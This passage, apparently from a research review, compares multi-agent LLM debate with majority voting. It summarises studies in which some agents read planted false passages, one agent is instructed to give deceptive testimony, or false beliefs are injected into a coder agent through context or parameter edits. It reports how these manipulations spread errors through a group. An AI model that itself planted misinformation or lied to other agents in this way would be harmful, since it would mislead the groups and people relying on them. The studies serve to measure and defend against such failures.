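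If the agents share one search result, either all of them read the false passage or none do, so the case that favours the vote, in which only one agent is exposed, never arises. On ETHICS, debate and the vote perform about equally when no agent is exposed, and debate is 11 to 24 points better when all are. Shared sources strengthen the case for debate over a vote, although both perform worst when all agents are exposed.

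These calculations do not account for debate's much higher token use, and they are based on the verified passages. With weaker passages, an exposed agent would be right more often, and the differences between the methods would probably shrink.

### Groups of five

Becker and colleagues also ran debates among five agents on WinoGrande, varying the number exposed from zero to five. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 183 verified questions, first under the voting rule and then under the last-speaker rule.

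| Exposed agents | Llama-3.3 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 85 / 87 | 75 / 85 | 79 / 81 |
| 1 of 5 | 76 / 78 | 68 / 77 | 78 / 75 |
| 2 of 5 | 65 / 64 | 59 / 66 | 67 / 70 |
| 3 of 5 | 62 / 63 | 45 / 52 | 65 / 67 |
| 4 of 5 | 52 / 56 | 45 / 57 | 55 / 62 |
| 5 of 5 | 50 / 52 | 37 / 44 | 51 / 58 |

Accuracy again falls gradually, by no more than about 14 points with each additional exposed agent. When the number of exposed agents rises from two to three, making them the majority, accuracy drops by only four points or less for Llama and GPT-OSS. It drops by about 14 points for GLM, but that model's figures are erratic. Under the last-speaker rule, for instance, its accuracy rises from 52% to 57% when a fourth agent is exposed. Each figure comes from one run and has a margin of error of about seven points, so small reversals like this one are not surprising.

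GLM scored low under the voting rule partly because the scoring program could not extract a clear final answer from about 17% of its responses in these five-agent debates, and each of those responses was a lost vote. This almost never happened under the last-speaker rule. The ten-point difference between the two rules when no agent is exposed is therefore weak evidence about which rule is better.

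Accuracy falls less steeply across the full set of 382 WinoGrande questions, where most of the added passages are weaker. As the number of exposed agents rises from zero to five, accuracy under the voting rule falls from 83% to 65% for Llama, from 72% to 51% for GLM, and from 77% to 62% for GPT-OSS.

The five-agent experiment had no matched vote, so it can't show whether debate becomes more accurate than voting as more agents are exposed, as it does with three agents. If five-agent votes followed the three-agent pattern, accuracy would stay high with up to two exposed agents and drop sharply at three. For GPT-OSS, a vote in which agents with the same context always agreed would score 83% before the drop and 39% after it, compared with 67% and 65% for the debates under the voting rule. Debate would then become more accurate once exposed agents were the majority, as with three agents, but this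 is a projection from the three-agent results.

The experiment also gives little reason to add agents to a debate when all of them have read the same passage. Under the voting rule with Llama, five exposed agents scored 50% and three scored 52%. With GPT-OSS, five scored 51% and three scored 48%. With GLM, five scored 37% and three scored 46%. Adding agents also uses many more tokens, because each agent reads what the others have written. A five-agent debate used about 62,000 tokens per question with Llama and 350,000 with GLM.

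### One informed agent and one misled agent

If a misled agent can sway a group, an agent with good information might sway it towards the right answer. To test this, Becker and colleagues ran three-agent debates in which one agent or all three read a relevant true passage. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on all the WinoGrande questions compared with debates in which no agent had a passage. All of these debates used the voting rule.

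| Agents with a passage | Llama-3.3 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, true | +4.7 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| Three, true | +5.8 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| One, false | −4.2 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Three, false | −17.0 | −23.3 | −21.2 |

A single informed agent produced between 48% and 81% of the gain that three informed agents did, while a single misled agent produced only 25% to 28% of the loss that three misled agents did.

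The percentages somewhat overstate the effect of true passages, though. Without any passage, the debates were already right on 82% to 86% of the questions, so three true passages had much less room to raise accuracy than three false ones had to lower it. One informed agent can easily produce a large share of a small gain. With GLM and GPT-OSS, one misled agent lowered accuracy by more percentage points than one informed agent raised it. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by slightly less.

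CWQ leaves more room for improvement, since debates without a passage were right on only about half of its verified questions. The asymmetry between informed and misled agents was smaller on CWQ. One informed agent produced 27% to 50% of the full gain, and one misled agent produced 8% to 35% of the full loss. GLM was an exception, because the misled agent's share (35%) was larger than the informed agent's (27%). With only 98 questions and one run, none of the gains from a single informed agent on CWQ was clearly distinguishable from zero. On ETHICS, true passages brought no improvement because the debates were already right on nearly 90% of the verified questions.

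A vote may not show the same asymmetry, because it should give little influence to a lone agent with a passage, whether the passage is true or false. That agent affects the result only when the other two disagree, and copies of one model seldom disagree on a question with two possible answers. On WinoGrande, a large share of the gain came from one informed agent, which hints that the discussion passed its information on to the others, but Becker and colleagues ran no matched votes with true passages to confirm this.

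## Why does discussion so seldom improve on a vote?

Discussion brings agents' answers closer together without making the average agent much more accurate. A vote can correct one agent's mistake because the other agents don't share it. Once agents have read one another's messages, they are more likely to be right or wrong together, so a vote after the debate has fewer isolated mistakes to correct. This lowers accuracy when most agents began with the right answer and can raise it when most began with a wrong one.

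### How one false answer spreads

Becker and colleagues traced false answers through debates in which one of three agents had read a passage verified to be false. In the first turn, the exposed agent gave the wrong answer its passage supported in 30% to 64% of debates, depending on the model and the test. In the rest, it either resisted the passage or made another mistake.

An exposed agent that gives a wrong answer is usually the only one to give it. Each unexposed agent disagreed with that agent in 50% to 93% of cases, while two unexposed agents disagreed with each other in 7% to 39%.

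Disagreement matters only if it changes an agent's answer. The adoption rate measures how often an unexposed agent that disagreed with another agent switches to the other agent's answer by the next turn. The table gives this rate from the first turn to the second, in per cent, with the range across the three models.

| Test | Adopts the exposed agent's wrong answer | Adopts an unexposed peer's answer |
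|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 10–32 | 26–39 |
| ETHICS | 20–25 | 48–50 |
| WinoGrande | 18–28 | 44–71 |

The exposed agent was less persuasive than an unexposed peer in all nine combinations of model and test, and clearly so in seven. From the second turn to the third, there was no clear difference. An unexposed agent that disagrees with another usually holds the right answer, which may be easier to accept, so the difference in persuasiveness does not show that agents can recognize a bad source. The rates for unexposed peers also rest on few cases, only about 18 for Llama on ETHICS, because these agents rarely disagree.

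A false answer can spread without being persuasive because the number of agents that switch to it also depends on how many disagreed with it at first. With Llama on ETHICS, an unexposed agent disagreed with the exposed one 75% of the time and adopted its answer in 23% of those cases, which gives 0.75 × 0.23 ≈ 0.17 switches per listener. It disagreed with an unexposed peer 8% of the time and adopted that peer's answer in 50% of those cases, or 0.04 switches per listener. The exposed agent therefore caused about four times as many switches, even though it was about half as persuasive when a listener disagreed with it.

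In the calling-code debate, if two unexposed agents both answer Cambodia and the exposed agent answers Laos, the only different answer either unexposed agent can adopt from another agent is Laos, which is wrong.

Becker and colleagues report 0.17 to 0.53 switches per debate towards the exposed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards a peer's. These totals exaggerate the contrast, because the exposed agent has two unexposed listeners and the peer has only one. Per listener, the exposed agent still caused more switches than a peer in eight of the nine combinations, up to about four times as many. The exception was GLM on CWQ.

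### Who speaks when

For each question, Becker and colleagues randomly chose the exposed agent's place in the speaking order, which stayed the same in every turn. Its answer was adopted 0% to 17% of the time when it spoke first, 8% to 33% when it spoke second, and 24% to 62% when it spoke last.

Timing may explain much of the apparent advantage of speaking last. When the exposed agent speaks first, the other two read its argument before giving their own first answers. If they still disagree at the end of the turn, they have already rejected the argument once. When the exposed agent speaks last, the other two answer before reading its argument, and the second turn is their first chance to respond.

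Speaking last also lets the exposed agent read two other answers before stating its own. With GLM on WinoGrande, the exposed agent gave the wrong answer in 94 debates when it spoke first but only 44 when it spoke last. Perhaps the false answers that remain come from the more convincing passages, which would also raise the adoption rate. With Llama on ETHICS, however, the exposed agent gave the wrong answer somewhat more often when it spoke last.

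A fixed speaking order can make false information look far more persuasive than it is. In a separate set of debates where the exposed agent always spoke last, unexposed agents using Llama on CWQ adopted its answer 66% of the time and a peer's answer 6% of the time. When the speaking order was random, the figures were 32% and 39%. Becker and colleagues found that different passages could not explain the discrepancy.

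### Why talk can help a misled majority

As the debate continues, exposed agents give the wrong answer less often and unexposed agents give it more often. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave the passage's wrong answer in debates with one exposed agent.

| Test | Exposed, turn 1 | Exposed, turn 3 | Unexposed, turn 1 | Unexposed, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 30–35 | 13–20 | 3–10 | 11–18 |
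| ETHICS | 53–64 | 31–47 | 16 | 26–31 |
| WinoGrande | 36–51 | 26–42 | 16–20 | 23–26 |

The average error rate over all three agents barely changes from the first turn to the third. Averaging the low ends of their ranges, and then the high ends, gives a change from roughly 28–32% to 28–36% on ETHICS, from 12–18% to 12–19% on CWQ, and from 23–30% to 24–31% on WinoGrande. The exposed agent improves by about as much as the other two together get worse.

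Convergence alone can therefore remove a group's advantage from voting. Suppose that an exposed agent is wrong 58% of the time and each unexposed agent 16% of the time, as in the first turn on ETHICS, and that they err independently. A majority vote would be wrong about 18% of the time. If the agents instead talked until they all agreed, without changing their average accuracy, the group would be wrong 30% of the time. Real agents don't err independently or always agree by the end, but this 12-point loss is close to what Becker and colleagues measured on ETHICS with one exposed agent, where debates under the voting rule scored 7 to 12 points below the matched vote.

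When most agents are exposed, convergence helps the group. An agent that alone has the right answer would lose a vote, but in a debate it can persuade another agent. Often at least one agent does have the right answer, because a false passage does not mislead every agent that reads it. If three exposed copies of GPT-OSS made their mistakes independently on the ETHICS questions, a majority would be right only 24% of the time, but at least one agent would be right 69% of the time. The real figure is lower than 69% because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but one agent is still sometimes right when the majority is wrong.

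However, few misled agents correct themselves. In the five-agent debates on WinoGrande, 10% to 36% of the exposed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. For Llama, the share rose from 15% when an agent had two unexposed peers to 36% when it had four. For GPT-OSS, it stayed between 17% and 27%, and for GLM, it did not improve once unexposed agents were in the majority.

This is consistent with the improvement in the three-agent debates. On WinoGrande, the share of exposed agents giving the wrong answer fell from 36–51% to 26–42%, a net drop of roughly a fifth to a quarter. So most misled agents kept their answer in both experiments. But in a small group, one correction can change the majority. If two of three agents are wrong and each has an independent 20% chance of correcting itself, there is a 36% chance that at least one will. That gives the right answer a majority,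 provided the third agent keeps its answer.

### A theory of debate without progress

Choi and colleagues, who found that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate, also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. This resembles Pólya's urn, a classic probability problem in which someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour.

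Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, meaning the share of its weight on that answer. If p equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, then

expected p after the next round = p now

A martingale is a quantity whose expected change at each step is zero, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. In the same way, a round of debate may strengthen or weaken an agent's belief in the right answer, but on average it leaves that belief unchanged.

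In a small example, three agents each start with a weight of 3 on Cambodia and 2 on Laos. Each answers Cambodia with probability 0.6, and then every agent reads all three answers.

| Agents answering Cambodia | Probability | New belief in Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives 0.6 again. The theorem concerns an individual agent's belief, but in the example discussion also slightly reduces the benefit of voting. A vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% after one round of debate, because the same set of answers has swayed all three agents.

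Choi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the accuracy of a vote when each agent's most probable answer is the right one. The bound applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over its closest rival. In the example, the lead is 0.2, so the group must have more than 50 agents. They give a separate result for smaller groups.

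Their experiments largely fit the theory. They ran five agents on seven tests, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen, a vote was right 76.9% of the time on average across the tests, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. The average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round.

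The Qwen arithmetic results are harder to reconcile with a martingale. A single agent was right 81% of the time and a vote 99%, but a debate in which every agent read all the others' responses scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. If individual accuracy had stayed constant, the group should have scored near 81% even with complete agreement, so discussion seems to have made the agents less accurate.

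Choi and colleagues also tested a form of debate that would be impossible in practice because it needs the answer key. Once an agent reached the right answer, a program stopped it from changing its mind. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 71% to 83%, well above the vote's score. So the agents often reach right answers and then abandon them. But the program would also lock in lucky guesses, so 83% is an overestimate of how often the agents had worked out the answer.

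### What a false passage changes

The theorem assumes that all agents start with the same belief, which is no longer true when only some of them have been exposed to a false passage. For example, two unexposed agents might start with a belief of 0.8 in the right answer and one exposed agent with 0.2, each with a total weight of 5. After one round, the expected beliefs are 0.725 for the unexposed agents and 0.35 for the exposed one. The average is still 0.6, but the beliefs have moved closer together, as the answers did in Becker and colleagues' debates. Choi and colleagues extend their theory to such mixed groups and show that a measure of the whole group's belief, which they call "collective intelligence", is still a martingale.

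In this example, a vote is right 70% of the time before any discussion and 66% of the time after one round. With two exposed agents instead of one, discussion raises the vote's accuracy from 30% to 34%. So a model in which no agent's arguments favour the truth can reproduce the main pattern in the experiments, where debate is worse than a vote when a minority of agents are misled and often better when a majority are.

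But this explanation cannot account for why debates in which every agent is exposed do better than a single exposed agent. The agents in such a debate start with nearly equal beliefs, so under this explanation their average accuracy should not change. On CWQ, the last speaker in a fully exposed debate was right 36% of the time with GLM, 31% with GPT-OSS and 40% with Llama, compared with 7%, 19% and 32% for a single exposed agent with the same task format. These are all answers from individual agents, so the difference cannot come from voting.

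The model also leaves out two features of a real debate. An exposed agent starts with a different belief, but it also keeps the passage in its context and rereads it every turn. Agents also read arguments, which may be good or bad, whereas the model gives every answer the same weight. The bound on voting also fails if the passage makes the wrong answer the most probable one.

Debate may also fail to improve on a vote when agents share a mistake from the start. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (NeurIPS 2024), Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu argue that debate among similar models tends to settle on the majority's opinion, so it is likely to settle on a misconception that the models share, perhaps from the same training data. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) call this a "tyranny of the majority", in which minority agents conform whether or not the majority is right. A false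 passage that most agents have read resembles a shared misconception, except that it can contradict what the models learned in training. Some exposed agents may recover because they can draw on that training, which is less help against a misconception that came from it.

### Debate without planted falsehoods

Researchers have also compared debate with voting when no agent has a false passage. If discussion were a good way to tell sound arguments from bad ones, debate should clearly outperform voting in these comparisons.

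*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on questions about knowledge, values and safety. Three copies of a model answered each question, then revised their answers over three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy revised the same number of times but saw only its own earlier answers. The control separates the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of having another try.

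On questions with a reference answer, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers with Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more accurate with Llama, which could be due to chance. After debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than after reflection, by 3.1 points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama. These comparisons exclude questions with numerical answers and questions with any unreadable response. Unreadable answers were most common before the discussion began, so counting them as wrong would have favoured debate.

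When three agents began split two to one and ended in agreement, they settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A vote would have given that answer immediately. If agents simply copied one another at random until they agreed, the majority's answer would win two thirds of the time, so debate favoured the majority slightly more than random copying would.

To measure how much independent judgement remained, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of "effective independent voters":

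n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated, which gives n = 3 effective voters, and 1 when they are always right or wrong together, which gives n = 1. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters (ρ of at least 0.9), compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Three matching answers after a long debate are therefore little more evidence than a single answer.

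Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents just after they had read the others' messages and forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen agents that went on to change their answer during debate, 65% already gave the new answer at this point, as did 52% of the Llama agents and 49% of the Gemma agents. In reflection, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. So the reasoning an agent writes during debate is often not what changed its answer. It therefore seems less likely that agents check a peer's claim carefully before accepting it.

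Agents are influenced by what they read from others. With Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer had about twice as much influence as the answer without the reasoning. This could help a false passage spread, since it supplies an argument as well as an answer. Agents also gave more weight to text labelled as their own. Changing only the label, so that a peer's response appeared to be the agent's own earlier one, multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by about two to four. That may help explain why so few misled agents correct themselves.

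Agents may also argue without changing their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. Some groups used copies of one model, and others mixed models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B. On each turn, Qian instructed the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

The instructions strongly affected what the models said about one another. In 71% to 96% of friendly replies, the model reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Their choices rarely changed. In debates between two models, only 4% to 5% of turns led to a different choice, and over whole debates, 92% to 97% of final choices matched the initial ones. After an objection, however, Qwen often endorsed its earlier reasoning less strongly while keeping the same conclusion.

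Qian could not measure accuracy because opinion questions have no right answer. Models may also hold political views more firmly than factual guesses. The rates can't be compared directly with Becker and colleagues' adoption rates, which count only cases where two agents disagree. But if agents rarely change their choices, a vote after the discussion will usually give the same result as a vote before it.

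Wynn and colleagues found larger changes, often for the worse. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some mixing strong and weak models. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random samples. After two rounds of debate, groups were less accurate than a vote on their first answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. All ten groups did worse on a test of common sense. The biggest loss was 12 points on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, for a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

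When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a reward for being correct did not reliably help. The models tested were weak by current standards, especially Mistral, which scored only 34% alone on MMLU. But the results cast doubt on Estornell and Liu's prediction that a group with diverse abilities should debate better, at least when some members are poor at the task.

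### What debate can add

Debate did improve scores in some of the same experiments. In Wynn and colleagues' study, six of the ten groups did better on school mathematics after debate, by up to 4.4 points, and the group with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist for questions on professional medicine, the agents scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. Mathematics may suit debate because an agent can check a peer's calculation step by step, but the arithmetic results show that this doesn't always happen.

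Agents may also accept true answers more readily than false ones. In another set of debates, Becker and colleagues gave one agent a relevant true passage. When that agent answered correctly and an unexposed agent disagreed, the unexposed agent adopted the correct answer 32% to 76% of the time on CWQ and WinoGrande. The corresponding rates for an exposed agent's false answer were 10% to 32%. The rates for true answers come from only 17 to 57 cases each, since the other agents usually had the right answer already. Agents that are wrong may also be less certain, and so easier to persuade of any answer.

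The strongest evidence that debate itself helps is the recovery on CWQ when every agent has read the false passage. Neither outvoting nor random changes can explain that recovery, so something in the debate must be helping agents recall facts that the passage had led them to ignore.

The recovery may not come from exchanging messages, however. Becker and colleagues did not test exposed agents that reconsidered alone, and in *The Cost of Consensus*, solitary revision helped as much as discussion. By contrast, Batra and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy fell when agents revised alone, making debate clearly more accurate than solitary revision. With Qwen and Gemma, the difference was inconclusive. Rerunning the fully exposed CWQ debates without letting agents see one another's responses would show how much of the recovery depends on discussion.

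## Does debate help when each agent holds different evidence?

Debate can help more when agents hold different evidence, because a vote cannot combine what they know. In most such experiments, groups do much better after the agents share their evidence. Most of the gain comes from the sharing itself, and less from the discussion that follows. Sharing can also allow one false report to mislead the group.

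### What a vote cannot do

In Becker and colleagues' debates, any agent could answer the question alone, so a vote worked well when most agents were unexposed. If each agent has only part of the evidence needed to answer, most agents will probably be wrong, and a majority vote will then be right less often than a single agent. For example, when three independent agents are each right 10% of the time, the majority is right less than 3% of the time.

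*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks of this kind, based on a design that psychologists use to study human groups. In one task, four agents choose one of three places to go in an emergency. All four know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, East Town is beyond a tunnel and has shelter, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

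Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. A third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts count against the tunnel. North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice, but no agent knows enough on its own to have a good reason to choose it.

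On this task and two similar ones, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly less than 1% of the time before discussion and 23% of the time after it. When every agent had all the facts from the start, they chose correctly 73% of the time without discussion. Human groups showed a similar pattern, with 12.5% correct before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% when everyone started with all the facts.

Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on all 65 tasks. Before discussion, the agents were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. After discussion, they averaged 30.1% across models, while a single agent with all the facts scored 80.7%. The gain from discussion ranged from nothing for GPT-5-Nano to 45 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose groups still scored 31 points below a single agent with all the facts.

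GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents mostly failed with partial facts and mostly solved with all of them. That filter guarantees a low score before discussion and a high score with all the facts, at least for GPT-4.1. It does not determine how much of that gap discussion closes, so the shortfall after discussion is a real finding. But the facts that all agents share always favour a wrong option, which makes these tasks harder than many real cases of divided evidence.

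### Sharing facts and discussing them

The groups failed mainly because agents did not mention what only they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 4% of the time after an ordinary discussion. When a program added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message, the groups could combine the facts and were right 93% of the time. The same change raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 17% to 98%.

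Telling the agents to share everything worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 20% to 47% on the three original tasks. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20. In an ordinary conversation, agents tend to agree on the option favoured by the facts they all have before they discuss the facts that only some of them hold.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, removed this obstacle by posting every agent's testimony on a board that all the agents could read. Each of their 120 stories involves five agents, who must say where an object ends up after several moves. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry.

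Lucas saw the final move but doesn't know it was final. Mason saw the turnip at the start and Hannah's move, but missed the others. Amelia saw only her own move, Ella saw the start and Amelia's move, and Hannah saw the last two moves. An agent can combine the testimonies into a sequence in which each move begins where the previous one ended. In every story, two or three agents together hold enough evidence to establish the answer, without counting Hannah or whoever has her role.

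Each agent privately named a location, or answered "unknown", at five points: after its own observations, after reading the board, and after each of three rounds of discussion. Yan and colleagues ran the stories with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, for a total of 360 runs. They excluded the vote of the agent in Hannah's role and counted a majority when three of the other four agents agreed.

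With only their own observations, the agents never reached a majority for the true location, and more than three quarters of their answers were "unknown". After they read the testimonies on the board, a majority chose the true location in 61.7% of runs. Three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the testimonies, and discussion added 10.8 percentage points.

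The vote taken after the agents read the board is a fair comparison for discussion, because the agents already have one another's evidence. It serves the same purpose as the matched vote in ordinary debates. It also shows that a developer could get most of the benefit by pooling the agents' evidence and then taking a vote.

### One false testimony

Yan and colleagues repeated every run, but this time the agent in Hannah's role, which had seen the final move, tried to mislead the others. In a third of the stories, it invented an extra move, such as the turnip going back to the green bottle. In another third, it claimed to have watched for longer than it had, so that an old sighting looked like the latest one. In the rest, it said that an early report from another agent had arrived after the final move.

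During discussion, the share of runs with a true majority fell from 72.5% to 14.2%. The table shows how the majorities changed, as a percentage of runs. The figures before discussion are calculated from the changes that Yan and colleagues report.

| Majority | After reading the board | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| True location, all agents honest | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| True location, one false testimony | 12.2 | 14.2 |
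| False location, one false testimony | 27.5 | 43.3 |

About 85% of the final gap between the honest and false conditions already existed after the agents had read the board, before they discussed it. Discussion then raised the rate of true majorities by 10.8 points when everyone was honest. With one false testimony, it raised that rate by only 1.9 points and the rate of false majorities by 15.8 points.

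Part of the fall to 14.2% comes from the study's design rather than from a failure of reasoning. Yan and colleagues told the agents that at most one of them might be unreliable. They also checked that, in every story with a false testimony, exactly two explanations fitted the testimony. Either the lying agent was unreliable and the object was at the true location, or the honest witness of the final move was unreliable and the object was at the false location. An agent with no private reason to trust either witness should therefore answer "unknown".

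The false majorities are better evidence of harm. They rose from 4.4% of runs in the honest condition to 43.3%, and more than a third of that 43.3% formed during discussion. The agents became more confident in an answer that their evidence did not settle. By the last round, the three agents who had not seen the final move endorsed the false testimony in 70.7% of their public statements and the honest witness's testimony in 25.4%.

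Skill at combining honest evidence did not protect against a dishonest agent. Of the models tested, Grok-4.5 had the highest share of true majorities when all agents were honest and the lowest when one was dishonest, a fall of 79 percentage points.

These results concern a deliberate lie rather than an honest mistake. A further test with GPT-5.5 is closer to an honest mistake, because the lying agent posted its testimony and left before the discussion, so it could not keep arguing. The others reached a true majority in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 when the agent left without posting any evidence. An honest but mistaken agent could have posted the same testimony, which would probably have done similar damage. But an honest agent that stayed for the discussion might have changed its mind.

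Yan and colleagues did not test a single agent with all the testimony, so their results can't show whether five agents do better than one with the same evidence. The closest substitute is a group of three observers who saw none of the events and read the public record after a discussion that included a lying agent. A majority of the observers chose the true location in 32 runs and the false one in 18, while a majority of the participants chose the true location in 31 runs and the false one in 51. The observers were misled less often, even though they read the false testimony and all the arguments for it. But they also read the rest of the discussion, so their answers don't show what a single agent could have done with the testimony alone.

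### Splitting documents among agents

In many applications, the evidence arrives in one place, and the developer decides whether to divide it among agents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a program fetches documents and adds them to a model's context. A single model can read all the documents, so its results are easy to compare with a group's.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate agent. Each agent first answers from its document alone. An aggregator model then reads all the answers and explanations and writes a combined answer with its reasons. The agents read this summary and may revise their answers. The process lasts up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer.

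RAMDocs, a test from the same paper, has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. One example is when Michael Jordan was born. A document on the basketball player gives 1963 and one on the computer scientist gives 1956, and both are correct. A third document gives 1998, which is a planted error. A majority vote would be unsuitable here because it picks only one answer and the question has two correct ones.

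A RAMDocs question comes with 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a correct answer, 0.6 support a false one, and 1.1 are irrelevant or low-quality. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in a real text with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as right only if it includes every correct answer and no false one.

They also used 1,000 questions from FaithEval, an existing test in which the documents contradict one another but only one answer is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by one model that reads all the documents and by a debate in which each agent reads one.

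| Model | FaithEval, one model | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, one model | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Debate beat the single model by 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but by only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs. With 500 questions, each RAMDocs figure has a margin of error of about four points, so Llama's gain there could be due to chance.

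The single model did poorly on FaithEval. Llama scored 26.7% with no documents, and reading them together added less than a point. GPT-4o-mini scored ten points lower with the documents than without them. Astute RAG, a more careful single-model method, narrows the gap with debate. The model writes down what it remembers, sorts all the passages into groups that agree or conflict, and chooses the most reliable group. This raised the single-model scores on FaithEval to between 34% and 45%, leaving debate 5 to 13 points ahead.

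Wang and colleagues also tested Llama with fewer rounds, which separates the effect of dividing the documents from the effect of discussion. After the first round, no agent has read anything from the others, and the aggregator has combined their answers once. This scored 37.8% on FaithEval. The 15.8-point advantage over a single model therefore splits as follows:

43.1 − 27.3 = (37.8 − 27.3) + (43.1 − 37.8) = 10.5 + 5.3

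Two thirds of the gain came from having the agents read the documents separately and combining their answers, and one third from letting them revise. On RAMDocs, extra rounds helped even less. The share of the agents' answers that were correct rose from 67.4% to 68.6%, but the agents found a slightly smaller share of the correct answers.

Revision mattered more without an aggregator. That version joined all the agents' answers together, so one misled agent could make the whole response wrong. Three rounds of debate raised its accuracy on FaithEval by 21 points, which suggests that many agents dropped false answers after reading the others'. An aggregator can discard many of the same false answers without discussion, which may be why the extra rounds added so little when the method included one.

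Wang and colleagues then increased the amount of misinformation. They took 200 questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added one, two or three documents that supported a false answer. With Llama, the accuracy of both single-model methods fell by 46%. Debate also became less accurate, but it remained more accurate than either method at every level. With three false documents and two true ones, a method that counted documents would have favoured the false answer.

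Dividing the documents among agents also protected correct answers with little support. When one correct answer was supported by a single document and the other by up to three, a single model tended to omit the less supported answer, and its accuracy fell by up to 8%. Debate's accuracy fell less because the agent with the lone document kept reporting the answer in it.

The comparison gives both sides the same documents, and the prompts for the single model and the aggregator include the same worked example. But debate uses more computation. On an average RAMDocs question, the agents may write up to 17 answers and the aggregator three summaries, while the basic single model responds once. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at handling many documents at once. So the study supports reading conflicting documents separately, at least for these models, but gives only modest support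 for debating them afterwards.

### Conflicting knowledge in programming

A group may also get around a false belief by finding another way to do the task. *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in groups that write short Python programs. Each group has a project manager, three coders and an executor that runs the code. Ju and colleagues gave one coder a false belief about something the task might need, for example that the function for removing duplicates from a list is "distinct()" rather than "set()". They did this either by altering the model's parameters (with ROME and MEND) or by adding text to its context (with IKE).

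They measured four things over five attempts at each problem. The completion rate is the share of attempts that produce a code file, and the task success rate measures how well the code passes its tests. The other two measure consistency. "Code writing robustness" is how similar the code's text is across attempts. "Code decision robustness" is the share of pairs of attempts that end the same way, either with correct code or with the same type of error. If three of five attempts are correct and the other two fail with the same error, four of the ten pairs match, so the score is 40%.

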